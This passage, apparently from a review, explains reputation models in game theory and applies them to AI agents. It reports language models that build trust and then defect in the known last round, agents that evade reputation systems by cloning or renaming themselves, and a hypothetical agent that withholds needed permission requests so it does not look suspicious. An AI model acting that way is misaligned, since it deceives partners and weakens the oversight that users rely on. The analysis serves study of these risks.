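The chance of 1/3 with three markets left comes from the same kind of balance as in the trust example, where selfish agents helped 60% of the time. If an ordinary incumbent always fought at this point, a fight would reveal nothing, the belief would stay at 0.1, and the next competitor would enter anyway. If an ordinary incumbent never fought, a fight would prove that the incumbent was a fighter. That would keep both remaining competitors out, so an ordinary incumbent would gain 4 at a cost of 1 and would want to fight after all.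 In equilibrium it fights one time in three, and a fight raises the belief to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

This makes the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out, and it enters half the time. An ordinary incumbent that fights loses 1 but has a one-in-two chance of earning 2, so on average it does as well by fighting as by accommodating. The competitor that enters with three markets left faces a 0.4 chance of a fight and gains 0.1 on average.

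Over the 20 towns, an ordinary incumbent earns 34 from the 17 competitors that stay out and, on average, nothing from the last three. If competitors were sure it was not a fighter, it would earn nothing. Even if they think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is a fighter, they stay out of all but the last nine towns, however many there are.

The effect is so large because a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is 0.5 or less. If the incumbent then fights, Bayes' rule divides the believed probability that it is a fighter by that chance, so this probability at least doubles. Starting from 0.1, it can double only three times without exceeding 1.

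In the first 17 towns nobody enters, so the competitors learn nothing about the incumbent. They stay out because of how it would respond if they entered. Similarly, in Milgrom and Roberts's model, as the competitors' doubts shrink towards zero, the probability of a price war vanishes, but the probability that the threat of one deters entry does not. Fear of a price war may therefore keep competitors out of a market even if no price wars occur there.

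The result depends partly on what competitors infer from unexpected actions, as Spence's did. With two markets and a prior of 2/3, Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium in which even a fighter accommodates the first competitor, because the second would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. They exclude it by requiring that a fight never lowers competitors' estimate of the probability that the incumbent is a fighter. With that restriction, the play described above is the only equilibrium outcome, except at a few exact values of the prior. The incumbent must also care enough about later markets. With these payoffs, if an ordinary incumbent values a unit of profit in the next market at less than a third of a unit now, it accommodates the first competitor that enters.

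An incumbent's reputation can keep competitors out even if they all know its payoffs are ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know, a point Kreps and Wilson credit to Paul Milgrom. The incumbent then fights to keep up its reputation among competitors that might still be in doubt, and each competitor stays out because it expects a fight.

The chain store's reputation hurts the 17 competitors that stay out, each of which would have earned 0.5 in Selten's equilibrium. Customers, whom the model leaves out, would presumably have paid less if those competitors had entered. The losses can be greater when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson consider an incumbent that repeatedly faces the same competitor, when each is unsure how much the other minds a price war. The competitor keeps entering and the incumbent keeps fighting, each hoping that the other will give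 in first. If both are ordinary, both lose money in every round until one gives in.

### Cooperation when both players know the last round

Selten's argument also rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Both players defect in the last round, so neither can gain by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that people in experiments commonly cooperate for a while and earn more as a result. They explain this by supposing that one player suspects the other of playing tit-for-tat.

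The players are Row and Column. Column believes that with probability q, Row is a type that can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Row is ordinary and wants the highest total payoff. To simplify the proof, we subtract 1 from each payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table and halve the result, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. Mutual cooperation then pays 1 each, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator 2, and cooperating against a defector −0.5.

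If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is ordinary, because tit-for-tat would never do this. From then on, Selten's argument applies and both players defect to the end. Row therefore gets at most 2 in this round and nothing afterwards.

To see what Row can get by cooperating, suppose n rounds are left. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Column then earns n if Row plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 0.5 if Row is ordinary. If Column defected in the previous round, it first faces one round of retaliation, but it can still secure at least q(n − 1) − 1. An ordinary Row can copy tit-for-tat, which keeps its total within 2.5 of Column's or above it. So Row can secure at least q(n − 1) − 3.5.

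If Row cooperates now, it gets at worst −0.5 in this round, and it has n − 1 rounds left in which to secure the amount just worked out. Cooperating is therefore certainly better if

−0.5 + q(n − 2) − 3.5 > 2, or n > 2 + 6/q.

If there is a 0.1 probability that Row is a tit-for-tat player, an ordinary Row behaves exactly like one as long as more than 62 rounds are left. Column learns nothing about Row's type during these rounds, but it knows that Row will repay cooperation and punish defection. Column loses something each time it defects, which limits how often it can defect in equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that does not depend on the length of the game. If we also exclude equilibria in which both players do worse than they would in another, they cooperate in every round until at most 63 are left, so a game of 1,000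 rounds has at least 937 rounds of cooperation.

These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, the same formula would allow defection in any of the last nine rounds, although Column would actually defect only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and report that it seems to predict behaviour well.

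The effect of doubt on cooperation depends heavily on what the players suspect. Suppose the only doubt is whether a player prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both still defect in every round. If both players' payoffs are in doubt, they can cooperate until near the end, but they can also defect throughout, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to. Suspicion that the other plays tit-for-tat does more to support cooperation because tit-for-tat punishes defection as well as rewarding cooperation.

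As in the chain store game, the doubt can be indirect. Column may know that Row is ordinary, while Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive Column, and Column plays along because it also gains from the cooperation. Row's attempt does Column no harm, and in a sense it does not deceive Column, whose beliefs were correct all along.

### How long observers can doubt a repeated action

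One could object that each of these results adds exactly the type it needs. A small chance that the incumbent always accommodates would not have deterred any competitor. Wolitzky describes a 1986 result by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin that strengthens this objection. In a long enough game, a suitable choice of unlikely types can support almost any average payoffs above those of a one-round equilibrium.

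Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, ask how badly an agent could do if it repeated the action it would most like to commit to. They answer this without working out the equilibrium, and their answer holds for any mixture of types, provided observers give some positive probability to a type that always takes that action.

The game below adapts an example from *Lecture 1* of Pei (2023). An agent offers a service to a new client in each period. It chooses between careful and careless work while the client decides whether to rely on it. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

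| | Client relies on the agent | Client does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works carefully | 2, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Agent works carelessly | 3, −7 | 0, 0 |

Careless work pays the agent 1 more whatever the client does, so in a single period the client does not rely on it and both get 0. The client would rely on the agent if it thought the chance of careful work was at least 0.7. An agent that could visibly commit to careful work would earn 2. (Committing to careful work just over 70% of the time would earn it almost 2.3, but the 1989 result covers only commitments to a single action. Fudenberg and Levine extended it in 1992 to random mixtures and to actions that observers see only through noise.)

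Suppose that clients initially give a probability of 0.01 to a committed type that always works carefully, and that each client sees all the agent's past work. Let π be the probability that the current client gives to careful work, taking every type into account. The committed type is certain to work carefully, so when the client sees careful work, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the committed type = old belief / π.

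The derivation in Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, applies this rule again and again. After T periods of careful work, the belief is

0.01 / (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_T).

This cannot exceed 1, because it is a probability. So the product of the π's can never fall below 0.01. Each period in which the client doubts the agent puts a number below 0.7 into the product, and the other periods cannot push it back up, because no π is above 1. If k clients have doubts, the product is below 0.7ᵏ, so k must satisfy

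0.7ᵏ > 0.01, or k < ln 0.01 / ln 0.7 = 12.9.

At most 12 clients can fail to rely on an agent that always works carefully. The careful work surprises each of these clients, and each surprise multiplies the belief in the committed type by more than 1.4. After 12 surprises the belief is at least 0.72, so a thirteenth is impossible because it would take the belief above 1. The doubting clients need not come first, and the argument limits only their number. The same formula gives a limit of three for the chain store, with its prior of 0.1 and threshold of 0.5, which matches the three markets in which Kreps and Wilson's competitors might enter.

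The prior has little effect on the limit, because the limit depends on the prior's logarithm. Lowering the prior from 0.01 to 0.0001 would raise the limit only from 12 clients to 25.

An ordinary agent is always free to work carefully in every period. In any Nash equilibrium it must therefore earn at least what this would bring. In the worst case, the 12 doubting clients all come at the start and the agent gets −1 from each of them, then 2 from every client after that. If δ is its discount factor, its average payoff per period is at least

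(1 − δ¹²) × (−1) + δ¹² × 2.

| Discount factor | Lowest possible average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.15 |
| 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 0.999 | 1.96 |

The bound is useless to an impatient agent, which could get at least 0 by being careless. A very patient agent is guaranteed almost 2, the Stackelberg payoff it would get by committing to a single action. If the other players had no doubt about its type, a patient agent's equilibrium payoff could be anything from 0 to 2.

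Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, distinguishes two meanings of reputation. In an endlessly repeated game with no hidden types, the agent may work carefully because clients would leave if it stopped. One can call this keeping up a reputation, but it is only one of many equilibria, and in others the clients never rely on the agent. When clients think the agent might be committed to careful work, such work changes what they expect in every equilibrium, so the equilibria that are bad for the agent disappear.

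### What the bound assumes and what it leaves open

The agent must be long-lived and patient. The observers must be short-lived, meaning that each cares only about its own encounter and so chooses its best response to what it expects the agent to do now. A long-lived observer might keep refusing to trust an agent that had always behaved well, for fear that the agent would change once trusted.

The observers must also see the agent's actions, even when they do not trust it. In the game above, later clients see the agent's careful work whether or not the current client relies on it. If a client had to hire the agent to find out whether it worked carefully, there would be Nash equilibria in which nobody hired it and nobody learned anything. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs changing for games where the players do not move at the same time, because observers may then be unable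 to tell some of the agent's strategies apart. The chain store avoids this problem because it wants competitors to stay out.

Finally, the agent has to survive the period of doubt. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that in many settings, such as the chain store, the observers' actions affect whether the game continues, and the bound can then fail. In the service game, if each refusal had a one-in-five chance of putting the agent out of business, the agent would survive 12 refusals only about 7% of the time.

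Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees the agent a payoff but implies little about its behaviour. The agent may never convince observers that it is committed, and Pei lists the assumption that it will as a common misunderstanding. In an equilibrium where the ordinary agent also always works carefully, careful work doesn't help observers distinguish the two types, so the probability they assign to the committed type stays at 0.01. Clients rely on the agent because they expect careful work from both types.

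A patient agent does not have to behave well. It may do better by revealing in the first period that it is ordinary and then playing an equilibrium that gives it at least as high a payoff. Pei describes a 2021 result by Yingkai Li and Pei on how often a patient agent takes the action it would like to commit to. In the service game, the result implies that an ordinary agent may work carefully in anywhere from about 61% to 100% of periods, with earlier periods counting for more. At the lower end, clients rely on the agent in 87% of periods, and it works carefully in 70% of those. The agent still averages a payoff of 2, while clients average 0, the same as if they never relied on it.

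So a reputation that is good for the agent may not benefit the observers, as in the trust example, where selfish agents helped just often enough to be trusted. The bound can't establish cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the observers are short-lived, since they defect whatever they expect the agent to do. Kreps and colleagues could obtain cooperation because the observer in their model plays again in the next round, when tit-for-tat will reward or punish its choice.

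### Language models in games with a known end

The 1982 models suggest that an agent that cooperates for the sake of its reputation should stop when no rounds remain in which the reputation could benefit it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) reports relevant data from 51,906 trials, in which 25 language models from seven developers were tested on 38 games. The prompts described the payoffs, stated the number of rounds in advance and showed the full history of play. They labelled the options with neutral letters instead of words such as "cooperate".

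The table gives cooperation rates for the ten-round games where players can cooperate or take advantage of each other, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Later rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | Above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Declines | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

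Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also dropped to 0% in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 56.3% and 58.9% of the time. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds in comparable experiments.

Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described. The timing fits, because round 10 was the first round in which a defection could not provoke retaliation. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10.

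But a model could behave the same way without modelling its opponent's beliefs. If it predicted that its opponent would play tit-for-tat, its best response would be to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this earns 32 over ten rounds, compared with 30 for always cooperating, 30 for defecting from round 9 on, and 14 for always defecting. A model might also have learned the pattern from the many game theory texts that recommend defecting in the last round.

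The opponents in these trials had no beliefs to influence, because nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, always defecting, or cooperating until the first defection. The models may have imagined an opponent with beliefs, since the prompt referred to another player, but the experiment did not test whether this mattered. A follow-up could test it by keeping the payoffs and the opponent the same and changing only whether future partners can see what the model does. Later experiments with public records among language models come closer to this.

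Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour also has more than one possible explanation. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not tend to reason backwards from the last round. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Some of its opponents were programmed to defect, so much of the fall from nearly 100% to 56.9% may have come from retaliation. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 kept playing something close to tit-for-tat to the end, as Kreps and colleagues' committed type does. The figures for individual models are also imprecise, because each of these nine models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

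A partner that saw only the first nine rounds would have trouble telling these two models apart. Gemini 3 Pro also rewarded cooperation and punished defection until the last round, cooperating 77.5% of the time after its partner cooperated and 2.8% after its partner defected. In round 10, it would exploit a partner that relied on this record.

A model's record may also be a poor predictor of how its next version will behave. In the reputation models, an agent's type never changes, but Affonso found large changes between generations. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. An observer that judged a new model by its predecessor's record could expect cooperation from a model that almost always defects.

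## When reputations fade, cause harm or cannot form

In the service game, clients can see exactly how the agent worked, and the agent cannot escape its record by changing its name. Real observers often know less. A client may see whether a program runs but not how carefully an AI agent wrote it, and may not recognize the agent if it returns under another name. Sometimes others besides the agent also have reputations to protect.

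### Commitments that observers see imperfectly

An agent that moves first can benefit from visibly committing to an action, as in Conitzer's game. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the other player sees can remove this advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) illustrates the result with the game below. The leader chooses S or C, and the follower sees a signal of that choice before making its own choice. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

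| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays C, which gives it 1.60 more than S whatever the follower does, and gets 3.20.

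Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and earn 6.40, so always playing S cannot be part of an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, both players choose C, and the follower ignores the signal because it already knows what the leader will do.

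In reply, van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, the leader plays S 90% of the time in one equilibrium. After a signal of C, the follower thinks the leader is equally likely to have played S or C, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, and plays S with probability 0.375. The leader averages 4.60, only 0.20 less than with perfect observation. Because the leader sometimes plays C, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal. Another mixed equilibrium is close to both playing C, but their theory of equilibrium selection favours the one near S.

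Huck and Müller tested the game on students, who met a new opponent in every round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Followers mostly treated the signal as if it were the action. After a signal of S, they played C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this.

*The Fragility of Commitment* similarly finds that if followers must pay a small cost to see the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. This is presumably because a follower who is sure what the leader did would not pay to check. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Software that reasons more exactly than Huck and Müller's students might therefore gain less from visible commitments, although neither paper tested this.

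### Reputations that wear out

An observer unsure of an agent's type has a reason to take noisy signals seriously, which is why Fudenberg and Levine could extend their reputation bound to noisy observation. But noise also prevents an agent from permanently keeping a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type, as Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*.

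Suppose clients in the service game see only results, and that careful work succeeds 90% of the time and careless work 60%. If an ordinary agent always worked carefully, its results would look like those of an agent committed to careful work. Clients would learn nothing about its type from a failure, and if they judged it only by its probable type, they would go on treating it as before. The agent could then save 1 by being careless. So ordinary agents must be careless at least some of the time, and clients can detect this in a long enough record. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the agent is ordinary, the probability that clients give to the committed type eventually falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium.

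The agent lets this happen because a single careless job does it almost no harm. Suppose clients think the committed and ordinary types are equally likely, and expect ordinary agents to be careless 1% of the time. One failure then lowers their belief in the committed type only from 0.5 to 0.493. At that rate of carelessness, it would take over 40,000 jobs for the belief to fall to about 0.1. But because each careless job does so little harm, the agent would be careless more often, and clients would learn its type sooner.

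If clients could see the work itself, one careless job would expose the agent, and fear of losing all its clients could keep it careful forever.

The reputation bound still holds because it concerns the agent's average payoff calculated at the start, and a patient agent can earn a great deal before its reputation fades. Later clients may fare quite differently from earlier ones, since play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game without hidden types. In some of those equilibria, nobody relies on the agent. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation needs a source of new uncertainty about the agent's type, such as a type that can change over time.

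### Honest agents that avoid looking dishonest

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a car mechanic who, unlike the agent in the service game, can protect his reputation by doing bad work. In the version in *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008), each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic knows which. Later customers see which repair he did, but not whether the car needed it. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, so he wants to do the right repair, but customers suspect that he may be a dishonest type who always replaces the engine.

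Suppose a customer gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. Customers of a dishonest mechanic lose 0.5 on average. If honest mechanics do the right repair, customers will hire a mechanic if they think the chance he is dishonest is below 2/3. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest.

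| Engine replacements in a row | Probability that the mechanic is dishonest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.78 |

An honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row when a fifth car comes in that needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1, but customers will stay away from then on, and without customers he can never show that he is honest. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2, but he proves that he is not the dishonest type and can earn 1 from every later customer. He prefers the tune-up if his discount factor is above 0.75.

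The fifth customer can predict that an honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs and that a dishonest one will replace the engine. Either repair is wrong half the time, so the customer stays away. The fourth replacement would then end the mechanic's business, so he wants to avoid that one too, and the fourth customer also stays away. The same reasoning applies back to the first customer. A very patient mechanic ends up with almost nothing, although he and his customers all want honest repairs, and he would earn 1 from each customer if they were sure of his honesty.

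Ely and colleagues find that two features are essential to the problem. Customers can refuse to hire the mechanic, which stops others from learning about him, and anything he does that makes him worth hiring may also produce evidence against him. Telling customers afterwards whether the repair worked does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. A small chance that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs does not solve it either, though a large enough chance does.

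Ely and Välimäki also show that these losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A customer who expects to return presumably has a reason to risk one bad repair to find out whether the mechanic is honest. An AI agent that serves only one-time users would lack this protection. It might, for instance, avoid asking for permissions that a task requires because several requests in a row would look suspicious.

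### Two bargainers who both want to seem stubborn

Kreps and Wilson's price war showed how costly a conflict can be when both sides have a reputation to protect. Abreu and Gul (2000) study this problem in *Bargaining and Reputation*, where two players divide a pie of size 1. Each player is probably flexible, but there is a small chance that it is stubborn, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Flexible players imitate stubborn ones, because a player that reveals its flexibility can do no better than give in to the other's demand.

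Suppose each player demands 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for whoever concedes, and each discounts the future at 10% a month. By waiting, a flexible player postpones getting 0.4, which costs it 0.04 a month. It gains an extra 0.2 if the other player concedes first. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the other concedes at a rate λ such that

0.2λ = 0.04, or λ = 0.2 a month.

In equilibrium, both players concede at this rate at unpredictable times, so a settlement takes about two and a half months on average. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. If the initial probability that it is stubborn is 0.01, that probability rises to 0.1 after about 12 months and to 1 after 23, by which time any flexible player would have conceded.

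A flexible player could do equally well by conceding at the start, so its expected payoff is only 0.4. Delay wastes at least 0.2 of the pie on average, and both players would do better by splitting it evenly. The waste would be just as large if the chance of stubbornness were one in a million. According to Abreu and Gul, it disappears only if stubborn types are all very rare and might make many different demands. Two equally patient players then settle quickly for about half each.

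A player does better if the other thinks it more likely to be stubborn. If the probability of being stubborn is 0.02 for the first player and 0.01 for the second, the second concedes immediately half the time. The first player's average payoff is then 0.5, while the second still gets 0.4. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, contrasts this with one-sided reputation, where a patient player can largely dictate the outcome. When both sides have reputations, neither wants to reveal that it is flexible, because that would mean admitting defeat.

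People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced stubborn types into bargaining experiments and found that the other participants imitated them.

Looking tough can backfire on a player with more than one dispute. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) consider a central player, C, who bargains with A and B at the same time. Everyone can see every concession, and C is either stubborn in both disputes or flexible in both. If she concedes to one opponent, the other learns that she is flexible, so she has to concede there as well.

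Suppose each dispute is over a pie of 1, all demands are 0.6, and the probabilities of being stubborn are 0.04 for A, 0.02 for C and 0.01 for B. If the disputes were separate, C would average 0.4 against A and 0.5 against B, or 0.9 in total. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's results imply that she gets less than 0.9 when the disputes are linked, though she can always secure 0.8 by conceding to both immediately. A is also worse off than in separate disputes, while B is better off.

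B gains because A, who seems the most stubborn, makes no concessions at first. While A waits, C delays the settlement of both disputes by holding out, but she can win a concession only from B. B has to concede faster than he would in a separate dispute to keep her willing to hold out, so he looks stubborn sooner if he does not concede. He therefore has less need to concede at the very start, and C may have to concede to him instead.

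In the model, linking the disputes never benefits C. It changes the players' payoffs only if A or B starts out as the player most likely to be stubborn. C's loss in cases like the example grows with the stakes of her dispute with A, and it persists even if all three players' probabilities of being stubborn shrink towards zero in proportion. Keeping the terms of her agreement with A secret may not protect her, because even the fact that they have agreed gives B some evidence that she is flexible, and she may have to concede to him immediately.

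### Starting again under a new name

A reputation also requires others to recognise the agent when they meet it again. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up the history attached to a name. In each round some players leave and newcomers replace them.

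If names are permanent, players can follow a rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and defect again, earning a payoff of 2 each time. Players could prevent this by all agreeing to defect forever after anyone defects once, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

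A sturdier convention is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway and become veterans in the next round. Suppose a tenth of the players are new in each round. A veteran who defects against another veteran gains 1, but starting again under a new name would bring an average of −0.8 in the next round instead of 1.1. That loss outweighs the gain, even allowing for the one-in-ten chance of leaving before the next round. The average payoff is 0.91, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. If a random public signal called for dues in only six rounds in ten, they would still deter defection and the average would rise to about 0.95.

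Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population sustains much more cooperation than "paying dues", in which veterans treat newcomers poorly. Newcomers have done nothing to deserve this, but nobody can distinguish them from defectors with new names. If veterans treated all newcomers well, a defector could change its name and escape its record without penalty.

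Charging for each new name would let veterans trust newcomers, but it would keep out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted issuer give each person a single, irreplaceable identifier for each community, using encryption to keep the person's real identity secret. This would support as much cooperation as real names would.

### Copied, renamed and updated AI agents

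Issuing one identifier per agent requires deciding what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem for AI. Developers can easily copy an agent, and an agent may still exist after they replace all its original parts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that dishonest operators could use swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents to evade reputation systems. It proposes identifying agents partly by "fingerprints" of their algorithms and behaviour.

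*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses an agent's incentives to keep its reputation or to take some of the value that others have entrusted to it and then build a new identity. If building a new identity is easy enough, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. Software can also automate this step, which makes Friedman and Resnick's problem more pressing.

The earlier models suggest further consequences for AI agents, although these are inferences, not findings. Copies with the same instructions probably have nearly the same type, so observers who know which agents are copies could pool the copies' records and learn that type faster. But the copies would then share a reputation, like C in her two disputes, so a concession by one could weaken the bargaining position of all the others.

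An update raises the opposite problem from a new name, because the agent keeps its record but may change its type. Suppose an agent's record gives observers a belief of 0.95 that it is cooperative. Each update has a one-in-five chance of replacing its behaviour with that of an agent drawn from a population in which half are cooperative. After one update, the belief should fall to

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

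After seven updates with no new evidence, it would be below 0.6, and the observer in the trust example would no longer trust the agent.

An agent can keep a stable identity and still change how it behaves towards others. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether deployed agents remember, follow and protect an explicit description of their identity, including through authorised updates. The models tested selectively left out parts of that description. Even an agent that preserved all of it could become less cooperative if the description did not cover how to treat others.

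One possible benefit of updates is that they could renew users' doubt about an agent, which Cripps and colleagues think lasting reputations need. If users know that each update might have changed an agent, they have a reason to keep watching its results, and the agent has a reason to keep doing good work.

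## Programs that model and plan over an observer's beliefs

In the reputation models, an economist works out what observers will believe after every possible history, and the agent's best strategy follows from that. A program that meets other agents in an unfamiliar situation has to track their beliefs itself. It can do this by treating an observer's beliefs as a hidden part of the state of the world that it can estimate, predict and change.

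### Planning with nested beliefs

Research on planning under uncertainty often starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent observes and what rewards it receives. The agent assigns a probability to each state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of anything it might learn.

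In a standard example, one of two doors hides a reward of 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door, or take a penalty of 1 to listen for a growl, which seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the door on the opposite side would lose 6.5 on average. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the opposite door would gain 6.7 on average.

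In the two-agent version, both agents face the same doors. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random door, so what the agents have already heard no longer helps them locate it. An ordinary POMDP can only treat the second agent as noise, for instance by assuming that it opens each door 10% of the time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead add possible models of the other agent to the state, and call the result an interactive POMDP. A model can be a simple rule, such as choosing at random, or a full description of a rational agent, including its payoffs and current beliefs.

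Those beliefs may concern other agents, so the framework sorts agents into levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about what level-0 agents believe, a level-2 agent about what level-1 agents believe, and so on. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe and want "theory of mind", and many papers use the term for these levels.

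Suppose a level-1 agent knows that the second agent starts with no idea where the tiger is and will therefore listen. The first agent listens too, hears a growl from the left and hears no door creak. It is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The probability that the second agent also heard a growl from the left is

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

The first agent has learned something about the second agent's beliefs without any communication, which helps it predict when the second agent will open a door. In a three-step version where the first agent starts out knowing nothing about those beliefs, it hears one growl and no creak, then predicts a 97% probability that the second agent will listen next. In the noise model, this probability is fixed at 80%.

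Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither see nor directly alter each other's models, so an agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes. If a planner's actions affect what an observer will believe, and the observer's response affects the planner's reward, then maximising expected reward takes this influence into account without any special instruction.

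In this approach, each agent responds as well as it can to what it predicts others will do. Unlike in the equilibrium models, the agents' strategies don't have to fit together, which avoids the problem of choosing between several equilibria. But an agent may fail to predict another that reasons at a higher level. Adding levels doesn't fix this, and an agent that could perfectly model everyone would have to model others' models of itself, which leads to a contradiction similar to the one behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

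Planning over nested beliefs also takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers M models at each of l levels must solve roughly Mˡ POMDPs, so ten models at each of three levels means about a thousand, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by tracking a random sample of possible nested beliefs instead of all of them. This makes beliefs easier to represent but does not reduce the number of plans to search. Later methods mostly stop at one or two levels and learn good behaviour by trial and error.

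### Actions that inform a partner

Some of the earlier work on choosing actions for what they reveal was cooperative. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied "legible" robot motion, from which a person can easily infer the robot's goal. For example, a robot reaching for one of two cups that stand close together might swing its arm wide of the other cup. This takes slightly longer than reaching directly, but a person can tell early on which cup the robot is reaching for.

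Dragan's method needs a hand-designed cost function. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020), agents instead learn which actions are informative. In the paper's method, policy belief learning, one neural network estimates a partner's private information from its past actions, and another chooses actions. Training alternates between the two networks, because when agents act differently, their actions mean different things.

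Besides the task reward, an agent gets a bonus when its action improves its partner's belief about the agent's private information. The bonus is ln(p/m), where p is the probability the partner now gives to the truth and m is the highest probability it gave to the truth before. If an action raises the probability from a previous high of 0.5 to 0.8, the bonus is ln 1.6, or 0.47. An agent that later confuses its partner loses the bonus and does not earn it again by correcting the mistake.

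Tian and colleagues tested the method on a two-player card game in which the first player's move is the only clue to its card, and the agents came close to the best possible score. They also applied it to bridge bidding. During training, an agent can usually consult its partner's belief network. In another version, it must instead use its own network to estimate what it would conclude from seeing its own action. This works only if the two agents interpret actions in much the same way.

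### Rewarding an agent for hiding its role

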